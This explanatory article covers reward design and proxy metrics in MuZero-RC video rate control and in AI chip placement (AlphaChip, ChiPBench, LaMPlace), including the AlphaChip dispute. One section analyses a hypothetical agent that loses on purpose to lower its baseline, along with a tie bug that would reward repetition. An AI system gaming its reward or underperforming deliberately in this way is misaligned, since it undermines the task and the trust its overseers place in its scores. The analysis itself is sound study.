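A video encoder saves space by discarding detail. The quantization parameter, or QP, is a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how much detail a frame loses. A low QP keeps more detail and uses more bits. MuZero-RC works with libvpx, an open-source encoder for the VP9 video format. The encoder goes through the whole video once to collect statistics, such as how much the picture moves, and encodes it in a second pass. During the second pass, MuZero-RC chooses the QP for each frame, using the statistics, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, and the target bitrate.

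Bitrate is the number of bits per second of video. At 512 kilobits per second (kbps), a five-second clip can take up 320 kilobytes. Looking ahead helps an agent avoid using most of this on a quiet opening and having too little left for fast action at the end. It also helps because the encoder builds many frames from reference frames, so extra bits in a reference frame can improve all the frames that depend on it.

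Mandhane and colleagues measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. An MSE of 65 gives a PSNR of 30 dB, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. The agent must maximize PSNR while keeping the bitrate at or below the target, and it learns the result only when the video is complete. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices with one quantity to maximize and limits on one or more others.

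### Why a fixed penalty weight fails

The usual approach, called Lagrangian relaxation, turns the constraint into a penalty:

reward = PSNR − λ × (bitrate − target)

The weight λ is the penalty, in decibels, for each extra kilobit per second. Suppose a video's PSNR is a constant plus 2.56 × ln(bitrate). One more kilobit per second then adds about 2.56 / bitrate decibels, so the gain shrinks as the bitrate rises. The agent does best by raising the bitrate until this gain falls to λ, which happens at 512 kbps when λ = 0.005.

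The target has no effect on where the agent stops. If the target is 256 kbps, the agent uses twice the allowed bitrate, and if the target is 768 kbps, it leaves a third of the budget unused. A second video that gains twice as much from extra bits would end up at 1,024 kbps with the same weight. Each combination of video and target needs its own weight:

| Target | Right weight, first video | Right weight, second video |
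|---|---|---|
| 256 kbps | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 512 kbps | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 768 kbps | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |

A designer could penalize only the bits above the target, so that the agent gains nothing by leaving budget unused. But an agent that cannot predict the final size exactly would still leave a safety margin if the penalty weight were large, and would still exceed the limit on demanding videos if it were small.

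For some problems, no weight leads to the best allowed solution. *Position* (2025), a paper on fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which the objective being minimized and the constrained quantity trade off along a quarter circle, so their squares always add up to 1. If the limit is 0.6, the best allowed solution has an objective value of 0.8. But with a weight below 1, the lowest total comes from ignoring the limit completely, and with a weight above 1, it comes from reducing the constrained quantity to zero, which raises the objective to 1.

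An algorithm can also adjust the weight during training, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it when the agent leaves room. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as a common method that is guaranteed to find the best policy given unlimited data. But *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the best policy. The theorem behind the guarantee concerns the best achievable score, and at the right weight, several policies can tie for that score, including some that break the limit.

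Mandhane and colleagues argued that rate control would need a separate weight for every video and target, or 100,000 weights for 20,000 training videos and five targets. They nevertheless trained a version of MuZero with the Lagrangian method, and needed several rounds of tuning to get one stable agent. It used 256 percent more bits than libvpx's own rate control for the same PSNR. It also had both of the problems that a wrong weight causes, exceeding the target by more than 5 percent in 25.5 percent of test cases and falling more than 5 percent short in about 74 percent. It came within 5 percent of the target in only 0.68 percent of cases.

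This trial is weak evidence against penalties in general, because it tested only one agent, as a baseline for a rival method. Cong, Shi and colleagues, in *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness*, made a weighted penalty work for neural video encoders. Their agent, which uses no tree search, is penalized for distortion and for how far the remaining budget is from zero, as a share of the target. They periodically updated the weights using results on separate validation videos, and gave the budget penalty a large weight on the last frame. The average bitrate error was 1.20 percent, but that figure doesn't show how often a video went over its limit, so it can't be compared directly with MuZero-RC's results.

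### The self-competition return

Mandhane and colleagues store two moving averages for every combination of video and target bitrate. One tracks PSNR and starts at 30 dB. The other tracks overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target, and starts at zero. Overshoot is negative when the bitrate is below the target. After each attempt, the new average is 0.9 times the latest result plus 0.1 times the old average, so it mostly reflects the latest attempt.

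Let P and O be the PSNR and overshoot of the new attempt, and P̄ and Ō the stored averages. The agent's return is

return = L × sgn(P − P̄) − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. L is 1 if O and Ō are both at or below zero, and 0 otherwise.

When the new attempt and the average are both within the limit, the last term is zero and the agent wins by improving the PSNR. When either is over the limit, L is zero and the agent wins by having the smaller overshoot. The table works through some cases with a target of 512 kbps:

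| Average of past attempts | New attempt | Return | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.0 dB at 505 kbps | 36.2 dB at 510 kbps | +1 | Better quality within the limit |
| 36.0 dB at 505 kbps | 35.9 dB at 480 kbps | −1 | Worse quality within the limit |
| 36.0 dB at 505 kbps | 39.0 dB at 513 kbps | −1 | Limit newly broken |
| 38.0 dB at 560 kbps | 36.0 dB at 530 kbps | +1 | Smaller breach |
| 38.0 dB at 560 kbps | 36.0 dB at 508 kbps | +1 | Breach removed |

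A 3 dB improvement in quality cannot make up for exceeding the bitrate limit by 1 kbps, so there is no need to decide how much quality should offset each extra bit. Mandhane and colleagues point out that the formula is still equivalent to a Lagrangian penalty with a weight of 1. However, the penalty now applies to wins and losses instead of decibels and kilobits. The quality term and the overshoot term are never both non-zero, so any other positive weight would produce the same winners.

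The scheme also puts every video on the same scale. A lecture with a still background might reach 45 dB at a bitrate that gives a football match only 32 dB, but the value estimate for either video is a number between −1 and 1.

This simple reward ignores the size of a gain. An improvement of 0.01 dB gives the same return as one of 3 dB, so an agent would prefer a certain small improvement to a 90 percent chance of a large one. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes a related problem in board games, where agents trained with AlphaZero's win-or-loss reward often play clearly inferior moves once victory is certain. Its solution was to rank all possible outcomes, including the margin of victory, without choosing a weight for the margin. In MuZero-RC, the moving baseline partly compensates for the lost information, because each improvement raises the standard for the next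 attempt.

### Losing on purpose

Because past results set the standard, an agent could in principle make later wins easier by losing on purpose. Suppose it can reach 40 dB on a video within the bitrate limit. If it drops to 35 dB, the average falls to 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 35 = 35.5 dB. It can then produce 36 dB, 36.5 dB and so on up to 40 dB, winning nine times in a row before it drops again. Its average return over the ten attempts is +0.8.

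An agent that stays close to 40 dB, with small random variations, wins only about half the time, so its reward averages about zero. The agent that loses on purpose earns a higher average reward, although its average quality is 2.3 dB lower.

MuZero-RC's training does not reward this strategy, because each return covers a single attempt. The stored averages are fixed before an attempt begins, so the deliberately bad attempt counts as a loss and every choice in it receives −1. The easy win that follows counts only towards the choices made in the later attempt, so the agent gets no credit for lowering the standard. The strategy would also be hard to carry out. The agent's inputs do not include the stored averages, and the training program picks videos and targets at random, so many other videos usually come between two attempts at the same one.

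The incentive could return if designers added a process that compares agents over many attempts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines this kind of problem in population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If the process ranked learners by their self-competition returns, a learner that happened to lose and recover in cycles could spread through the population. Ranking them by actual PSNR and bitrate would avoid this. Mandhane and colleagues describe no such selection process, so the danger is hypothetical for MuZero-RC.

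Accidental losses add noise to the training signal, because one poor attempt lowers the average enough that a mediocre attempt can win next time. A slower-moving average would reduce this noise but take longer to catch up when the agent improves.

An agent could also stop improving and repeat its last attempt exactly. The formula gives a return of zero for a tie, but the published pseudocode gives +1, so identical attempts would keep winning. Exact repetition is unlikely during training, because the agent would have to choose the same QP for each frame as it did in the last attempt.

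### Ranked Reward and later uses

Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, had already dealt with ties in an earlier form of self-competition. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent to pack boxes into the smallest possible container. They gave it +1 for beating a chosen percentile of its last 250 scores, such as the 75th, and −1 for falling below it. They broke ties at random unless the packing was perfect. If a tie always counted as a win, the agent could keep earning +1 without improving.

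Ranking also makes small differences easier to learn from. In one packing problem, the best possible solution scored 1 and the next best scored 0.96. A value estimate has trouble separating scores that close, but ranking can turn them into a win and a loss. With ten boxes in three dimensions, networks trained with ranking at the 75th percentile averaged 0.90 when they played without search, compared with 0.81 for networks trained on the raw score. In two dimensions, ranking made little difference.

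The percentile determines how strong the imaginary opponent is. The 75th percentile gave the fastest learning on small problems, but the 50th generally worked best on larger ones. At the 90th percentile, the agent rarely won, and learning became less stable.

Ranked Reward compares all problems with the same threshold, so an agent can lose on a hard problem even if it finds the best possible solution. Laterre and colleagues recognised this as a source of noise, although their packing problems were similar enough in difficulty for the method to work. Videos vary much more in difficulty. With a shared threshold of 40 dB, the agent would always win on the lecture and always lose on the football match, and it would learn little from either. MuZero-RC solves this by storing a separate average for each combination of video and target bitrate.

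The separate averages make training harder to scale, because the agent has to encode every video several times at every target before the averages become useful. MuZero-RC's training covered 400 million frames. If a typical clip has 150 frames, that is about 2.7 million attempts, or 27 for each of the 100,000 combinations of video and target. Doubling the number of videos would double the number of attempts needed. Mandhane and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the baseline for videos it has not seen.

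Later work has used self-competition with mixed success. Wang, Preuss and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning*, applied Ranked Reward to a pencil-and-paper puzzle whose goal is to make as many moves as possible. Their agent made 67 moves, one short of the best human result but well below the computer record of 82. They warn that a short list of past scores can fill with results close to the agent's current best, leaving it stuck there.

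Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, tested whether a single past score tells the agent enough. They used AlphaZero-type search on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and on scheduling jobs across machines. One version had to beat the final score that an earlier version of itself achieved on the same problem. Another compared its position with the earlier version's at every step. The table shows how far the average solution was above the best known one:

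| Problem | No self-competition | Past final score | Step-by-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 0.58% | 0.83% | 0.17% |
| 100 cities | 27.15% | 44.43% | 3.16% |
| 15 jobs, 15 machines | 29.0% | 17.8% | 18.4% |
| 30 jobs, 20 machines | 34.4% | 222.1% | 30.6% |

Competing against a final score helped on the smaller scheduling problem but failed on the larger one. From a loss, the agent learns that its solution was worse, but not where it went wrong. The results in the table come from single training runs, though the step-by-step method also beat its single-player rivals when Pirnay and colleagues repeated some of the tests with four different random seeds. Their method needs no stored history because the earlier version of the agent can attempt any new problem, but running that version adds computation.

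In *Beyond Games*, Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) reviewed 129 articles that apply neural-network-guided tree search outside games. The search tended to beat simpler methods in the articles' comparisons, but Kemmerling et al. caution that this could be because researchers mostly publish positive results.

### Results on 3,062 clips

Mandhane and colleagues tested MuZero-RC on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos. They encoded each clip at nine targets from 256 to 768 kbps, four of which the agent had not seen in training. They also tested an "augmented" version, which replaces PSNR in the return with

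PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot

Overshoot is negative below the limit, so this version can win by saving bits when it cannot improve the picture. With a weight of 0.005, saving 20 kbps counts as much as gaining 0.1 dB. That weight is roughly the average gain in decibels from one extra kbps across the training videos.

| Rate control | Over the limit | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
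| libvpx | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero-RC | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |
| MuZero with Lagrangian penalty | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |

MuZero-RC exceeded the bitrate limit about a third as often as libvpx, yet used more of its bit budget. Most of libvpx's violations were small, and Mandhane and colleagues note that a small overshoot is acceptable in practice. The augmented version came close to the target less often, as expected of an agent that benefits from saving bits.

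The augmented version brings back a fixed penalty per bit, but applies it only when the new attempt and the average are both within the limit. A poorly chosen weight can therefore waste quality or bits, but it doesn't reward the agent for exceeding the limit. Small changes to the weight made no significant difference. Chip-layout agents depend more on such weights because their objective is a weighted sum of several quantities.

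Self-competition reduces violations but does not make them impossible. The reward penalizes a violation no more than a small loss of quality, and it encourages the agent to use nearly all of its bitrate budget, so a small misjudgement can put the video over the limit. AlphaZero rules out illegal moves in advance, but MuZero-RC cannot do the same because no single QP is illegal. Whether a video breaks the limit depends on all its frames, and a frame's exact size is unknown until it has been encoded. A service that needed a strict limit would have to add a check outside the reward, such as re-encoding any oversized video with higher QPs.

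Mandhane and colleagues ran these tests without tree search, because rate control has to be fast. MuZero-RC used 200 search simulations per frame in training, but in the tests it took the QP its policy network gave the highest probability. The learned model can mispredict how the encoder will respond, and it therefore affected the test results only through what the policy had learned. The tests do not show whether more search would have improved the videos or made the agent fit PSNR more closely at the expense of other qualities.

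### PSNR as a proxy for what viewers see

PSNR is itself a proxy metric, because viewers do not notice all pixel errors equally. If every pixel is too bright by 5 units, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is about 34 dB. If 1 percent of the pixels are wrong by 50 units and the rest are perfect, the PSNR is the same. Viewers might not notice the slight change in brightness, but they could easily notice a damaged patch on someone's face.

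Mandhane and colleagues therefore also measured the results with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the picture, and VMAF, a measure from Netflix that combines several measurements using a model trained on viewers' ratings. For each measure, they calculated how many fewer bits the agent needed than libvpx to reach the same quality, averaged over the range of bitrates:

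| Quality measure | Saving, MuZero-RC | Saving, augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| SSIM | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| VMAF | 0.53% | 1.88% |

The saving is largest by PSNR, the measure the agent was rewarded for. The augmented version's saving is less than a third as large by VMAF. If VMAF is closer to what viewers see, PSNR overstates the benefit, although the agent still improved on libvpx by all three measures. These averages show that PSNR is an imperfect proxy, but they don't show that the agent exploited it.

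A designer could reward the agent for VMAF instead, as Mandhane and colleagues suggest. VMAF would then no longer be an independent check, and the agent might learn to produce video that VMAF overrates. Ratings from human viewers would be a better test.

### MuZero-RC on YouTube

DeepMind reported in February 2022 that MuZero-RC had reduced bitrate by an average of 4 percent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, without reducing quality. Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022) reported that most YouTube videos were already using the system. The 4 percent figure is lower than the 6.28 percent from the tests, but the videos differed, and DeepMind did not say which quality measure it had used. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) repeated the figure and added that MuZero was also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames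 and which ones it uses as references.

The DeepMind researcher Chenjie Gu told Kahn about two unexpected behaviors in MuZero. Engineers usually give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero made a real improvement on this rule. It often gave the most bits to only one of these frames, because in many videos the other then needed far fewer.

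The other habit made videos worse. In slideshows, viewers care about the still slides, but MuZero often gave more bits to the transitions between them, where the picture changes most, and too few to the slides. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules for slideshows. Gu attributed the mistake to MuZero's lack of information about how people watch videos, which suggests that the reward gave more weight to the transitions than viewers do. But Gu did not say whether these encodings scored well on PSNR, so it is unclear whether the agent was exploiting the score or making poor choices on an unusual kind of video.

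## Wirelength and other stand-ins in chip placement

Mandhane and colleagues could score MuZero-RC on real compressed video because encoding a five-second clip takes little time. Chip designers may wait hours to find out how good a layout is, so programs that arrange the parts of a chip optimize proxy metrics, chiefly an estimate of how much wire the layout will need.

### Macro placement and the wait for a result

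A chip design lists components and the connections between them, and placement gives each component a position. Macros are large blocks such as memories, and a design may have from ten to more than a thousand of them. Standard cells are tiny logic circuits, often numbering in the hundreds of thousands. Designers usually place the macros first. Software then places the cells around them, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and plans the path of each wire, a step called routing.

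A chip's power use, speed and area can be measured accurately only after the design is routed. Speed depends on slack, the time to spare when a signal arrives. A chip with negative slack cannot run reliably at its intended clock speed. Suppose three signals have slacks of +20, −50 and −100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The worst negative slack is −100 picoseconds, and the total negative slack is −150, the sum of the two negative values.

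In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) took layouts of ten open-source circuits through the whole process, which took an average of 3.7 hours per layout. Learning agents typically need tens of thousands of trials for each circuit (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LaMPlace*). At 3.7 hours each, ten thousand trials run one after another would take more than four years. Estimating the wirelength takes less than 0.01 hours.

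### Wirelength, density and congestion

A net is a group of pins that the chip must connect. A program estimates a net's wirelength by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins. The sum of these estimates over all nets is the half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL.

Suppose a net has pins at (1, 1), (4, 5) and (6, 2). Their bounding rectangle runs from 1 to 6 across and from 1 to 5 up, so the HPWL is 5 + 4 = 9. Because chip wires run horizontally and vertically, 9 is also the shortest length of wire that can connect these three pins. With more pins, HPWL can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have an HPWL of 2, but connecting them takes 3 units of wire. Real wires can be longer still because they detour around crowded areas.

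HPWL also counts every net equally, which is a more serious problem for timing. If a program shortens a thousand wires that had time to spare and lengthens one on the slowest path, HPWL falls but the worst slack gets worse.

Minimising wirelength alone would favour squeezing everything together, so placement programs add penalties for crowding. They divide the chip into a grid and measure density, which is how full the grid squares are, and congestion, which is how much of the available routing space the expected wires would need.

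### AlphaChip's cost

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published AlphaChip in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip treats placement as a single-player game in which each move puts one macro on a grid square. After the last macro, a separate program places the standard cells, and the agent receives the negative of this cost as its reward:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

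The *Nature* paper set both λ and γ to 0.01. The code that Google released in 2022 defaults to 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and a Google engineer later advised outside researchers to use 0.5 for both. The terms may be scaled differently in the paper and the code, so the weights are not directly comparable. Someone still has to decide how much of one quantity to give up for another, as with a penalty on bitrate.

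A Google follow-up, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), lists further shortcuts that make the cost function faster to compute. The program groups standard cells into clusters, ignores where each pin sits on its component, and limits positions to the grid. The paper found that these approximations saved a lot of time without significantly harming the feedback.

AlphaChip has no tree search, but *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) notes that another placement program, EfficientPlace, combines Monte Carlo tree search with reinforcement learning. EfficientPlace's objective is cruder than AlphaChip's. According to Geng and colleagues, it minimizes macro HPWL, which counts only the connections between macros and ignores the standard cells.

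### How well the cost predicts the finished chip

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; substantially revised March 2026) is the most detailed test of AlphaChip's proxy cost. The team, from the University of California, San Diego, trained AlphaChip on Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. They then took 30 of its layouts through routing with commercial software and compared the proxy cost with the final results.

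They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs in which the layout with the lower cost also has the better result, minus the share in which it has the worse one. A value of 1 means that the lower-cost layout has the better result in every pair, and 0 means that picking the lower-cost layout is no better than chance.

| Final result | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked correctly |
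|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

The proxy cost predicts wirelength and power to some extent but hardly predicts timing. With 30 layouts, an unrelated proxy would often score as high as 0.1 by chance, so the three lowest values are indistinguishable from zero.

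Cheng and colleagues included only layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0. Correlation tends to fall among the best candidates because their scores are similar, so the proxy cost might be better at separating good layouts from terrible ones. But an optimizer soon stops producing terrible layouts and, late in training, chooses among low-cost ones. The correlations for low-cost layouts indicate how well the proxy cost can guide that choice.

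Including layouts with higher proxy costs would not necessarily have helped either. The human expert's layout of the same chip had a proxy cost of 1.461, far above the cutoff, but it had the best timing of the seven layouts that Cheng and colleagues compared.

Proxy cost tracks timing more closely in their other data. They trained AlphaChip nine times on this design to see how much the results varied, and across those nine layouts the Kendall correlation between proxy cost and total slack works out at 0.72. Across ten layouts from simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, it is 0.29. These samples are even smaller than the sample of 30, but they suggest that the near-zero timing correlation may not hold for every set of layouts.

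The cost can also be misleading when used to compare layouts from different methods. The table shows results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process. Wirelength is relative to that of pre-trained AlphaChip, and the slacks are relative to the clock period, so −0.049 means the slowest signal arrives 4.9 percent of a clock cycle late.

| Layout method | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | Worst slack | Total slack |
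|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.683 | 0.867 | −0.084 | −45.5 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.825 | 1.000 | −0.059 | −42.7 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.876 | 0.662 | −0.087 | −138.9 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.940 | 1.189 | −0.099 | −80.0 |
| RePlAce | 1.002 | 0.751 | −0.098 | −143.9 |
| Human expert | 1.105 | 0.709 | −0.049 | −15.4 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. It also needs 18 percent less wire than the annealed layout, which has the lowest cost. The parts of the cost show why it scores so badly:

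human: 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.949 + 0.5 × 1.152 = 1.105

annealing: 0.058 + 0.5 × 0.640 + 0.5 × 0.610 = 0.683

The human layout is slightly better on estimated wirelength, so the whole difference in cost comes from congestion and density. Those terms are meant to identify layouts that the software will struggle to route. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that human layouts of their large designs routed about as cleanly as AlphaChip's, despite a worse congestion score. A program can therefore keep lowering the cost by spreading components out after the layout is easy to route.

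BlackParrot is an especially clear example of a wider pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. The human layouts had a higher proxy cost than those from pre-trained AlphaChip and annealing in all nine cases, but the best or joint-best total slack of any method in six. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six cases, but AlphaChip had better total slack in most of the nine.

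### The dispute over AlphaChip

The correlation study is part of a long argument about whether AlphaChip works as well as Google claimed. In *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placer. Critics could not check these claims directly because most of the test designs were blocks of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Google kept those designs private.

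A group inside Google argued in 2022 that properly implemented annealing did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the group's paper, and a company committee concluded that the paper's experiments did not support its claims. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published the first version of their assessment, which also favoured annealing. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who co-wrote the internal Google paper, then combined both studies in a critique that questioned the *Nature* paper's methods and the conduct of the research.

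*Nature* investigated and published an addendum by AlphaChip's creators in September 2024. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny misconduct and report that the journal found entirely in their favour. Markov replied that none of the major concerns had been addressed and that the results could not be reproduced without Google's private data, according to DCD's *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

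Several participants have a stake in the answer. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

The technical core of the reply concerns pre-training, which means practising on other chips before starting on the target. Mirhoseini and Goldie had already raised this in March 2023, as The Register (2023) reported. Goldie and colleagues compare testing AlphaChip without it to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, before it had seen a game of Go. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had used less computing power, stopped training too early and tested outdated manufacturing processes. The 2026 revision changed the experiment on most of these points:

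| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | – | 200 | 400 |
| Process, in nanometres | 7 or smaller | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

Cheng and colleagues defend their use of eight processors by citing a Google paper that recommends this setup, and they used the same batch size as the *Nature* paper. They also tested their setup on a 7-nanometre version of Ariane that Google had made public. Google's best run had a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues got lower costs with AlphaChip, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, so they had not handicapped it on that design. Annealing reached 0.750.

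Pre-training helped in some cases. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, training from scratch failed, but Google's pre-trained model reached a cost of 0.707. Annealing did slightly better, at 0.693, with far less computation. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, Cheng and colleagues estimate that pre-trained AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours, annealing 896 and the commercial placer less than 3.

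The revision therefore answers most of the objections to the experimental setup, but it can't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's private designs. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium, as well as 7 in a general-purpose processor. They also describe a blind study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final metrics. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied, and produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Unlike the proxy cost, this is evidence about finished layouts, but outsiders can't examine the designs or rerun the comparison.

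In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the Taiwanese company MediaTek endorses the method, which it has extended for its own chips. Patrick Madden, a placement researcher at Binghamton University, asked in Communications of the ACM why Google does not run the public benchmarks itself if AlphaChip works so well. Goldie and colleagues point to their published results on Ariane and on a 2015 contest benchmark, and note that no open benchmark represents the newest manufacturing processes. They do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 revision.

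The two sides disagree about the proxy less than their tone suggests. Goldie and colleagues describe the correlations in the 2023 study as weak but positive, and argue that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated objectives. They objected that Cheng and colleagues had tested only one design, in an old process, without adjusting the cost weights. They also objected to the exclusion of layouts with a cost above 0.9. The revision used a newer process and a cutoff of 1.0 but still tested only one design.

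Engineers can also get good chips from a weak proxy if they check the results. Google's chip designers could route a handful of AlphaChip's layouts and keep one only if its final metrics were good. These measurements are slow, but they meant the designers did not have to trust the proxy cost, which only had to help AlphaChip produce some good candidates.

### Six AI placers on twenty circuits

AlphaChip's cost function includes more than wirelength, but many later AI placers optimize wirelength alone. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark that measures how these placers affect the finished chip. They ran six AI placers on 20 circuits, including general-purpose, graphics and AI processors, and took every layout through the remaining design stages.

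Chen and Han report that the final results of all six placers were worse overall than those of Hier-RTLMP, a conventional placer in the open-source OpenROAD design software. In the same benchmark, the correlation between macro HPWL and worst slack was only −0.08. Hier-RTLMP uses the design's logical structure and data flow as well as wirelength. Wang and colleagues say that AI placers often overlook data flow and regularity (how neatly the macros line up).

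Chen and Han also compared methods on five ChiPBench circuits. DREAMPlace, which uses gradient descent to reduce wirelength and density, had the lowest HPWL of the existing methods but the worst timing. On average, its worst negative slack was 1.61 times as large as Hier-RTLMP's, and its total negative slack was 1.92 times as large. The total varied widely between circuits, from 39 percent smaller than Hier-RTLMP's on one to more than five times as large on another.

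Papers can report very different wirelengths for the same placer. In *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026), a talk about tracking experimental results, Madden compared two papers that tested the AI placer ChiPFormer. One reported a wirelength of 1.67 and the other 3.35, while the confirmed figure for RePlAce was about 2.15. ChiPFormer is therefore either clearly better or much worse than RePlAce, depending on which paper is right. Madden had found similar confusion in 2001, when differences in file formats alone could change reported results by a factor of four.

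In 2026, a contest held by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl still ranked entries by average proxy cost on an IBM benchmark suite, and required that no macros overlap. *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, by naveenvenkat, reports a winning average of 0.9507. A contest like this can identify which placer best minimizes the proxy cost, but not which one produces the fastest chips.

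### Learning to predict later stages

When the final result takes too long to measure, a neural network can be trained to predict it. For LaMPlace, Geng and colleagues generated 200 layouts for each of six circuits, measured wirelength, congestion and timing after placing the standard cells, and trained a network on the 1,200 examples. For each pair of macros, the network estimates how the distance between them affects the chip. The prediction is a sum over all pairs, with terms in r, 1/r and 1/r², where r is the distance, so the program can quickly calculate how each possible position for the next macro would change the prediction. LaMPlace then chooses the free position with the best predicted result, and an evolutionary search repeats the process with variations.

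Geng and colleagues compared LaMPlace with three other placers on eight circuits, including two that it had not been trained on. LaMPlace improved the two slack measures by an average of 30 and 43 percent over the best result from the other three.

One circuit, superblue4, shows how badly macro HPWL can mislead a search:

| | WireMask-EA | LaMPlace |
|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL (× 10⁵) | 7.27 | 100.66 |
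| HPWL with standard cells (× 10⁹) | 11.60 | 2.48 |
| Worst slack (× 10³ picoseconds) | −87.09 | −77.61 |

WireMask-EA is an evolutionary search that minimizes macro HPWL, and the value for its layout was about one-fourteenth of LaMPlace's. But once the standard cells were in place, WireMask-EA's layout needed almost five times as much wire as LaMPlace's. LaMPlace had put the macros along the edges of the chip, which lengthened the connections between them but left the centre free for the cells. LaMPlace learned this strategy, which experienced designers also use, from its training data.

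LaMPlace's training data stop before the clock network and routing, however, and Chen and Han tested whether timing at that stage predicts the final result. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits by varying Hier-RTLMP's settings, and compared the ranking at each stage with the final ranking by worst slack. The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman's, which also runs from −1 to 1):

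| Measurement | Correlation with final worst slack | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the final result) | 3.7 |

Global routing plans which regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing then sets its exact path. Global routing provides most of the useful timing information in about a twentieth of the time. Measuring earlier, right after the clock network is built, is only slightly faster and much less reliable. The correlation was 0.83 on one circuit but −0.31 on another, where choosing the layout that looked better at that stage would usually have meant choosing the worse one.

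LaMPlace learned from timing data of the kind available before the clock network is built, which was hardly more informative than HPWL. This helps explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Geng and colleagues found that LaMPlace did better than other AI placers on ChiPBench circuits, but Chen and Han reported that its worst slack was 1.32 times Hier-RTLMP's. LaMPlace improved on methods that minimize wirelength, but not on Hier-RTLMP, the conventional placer.

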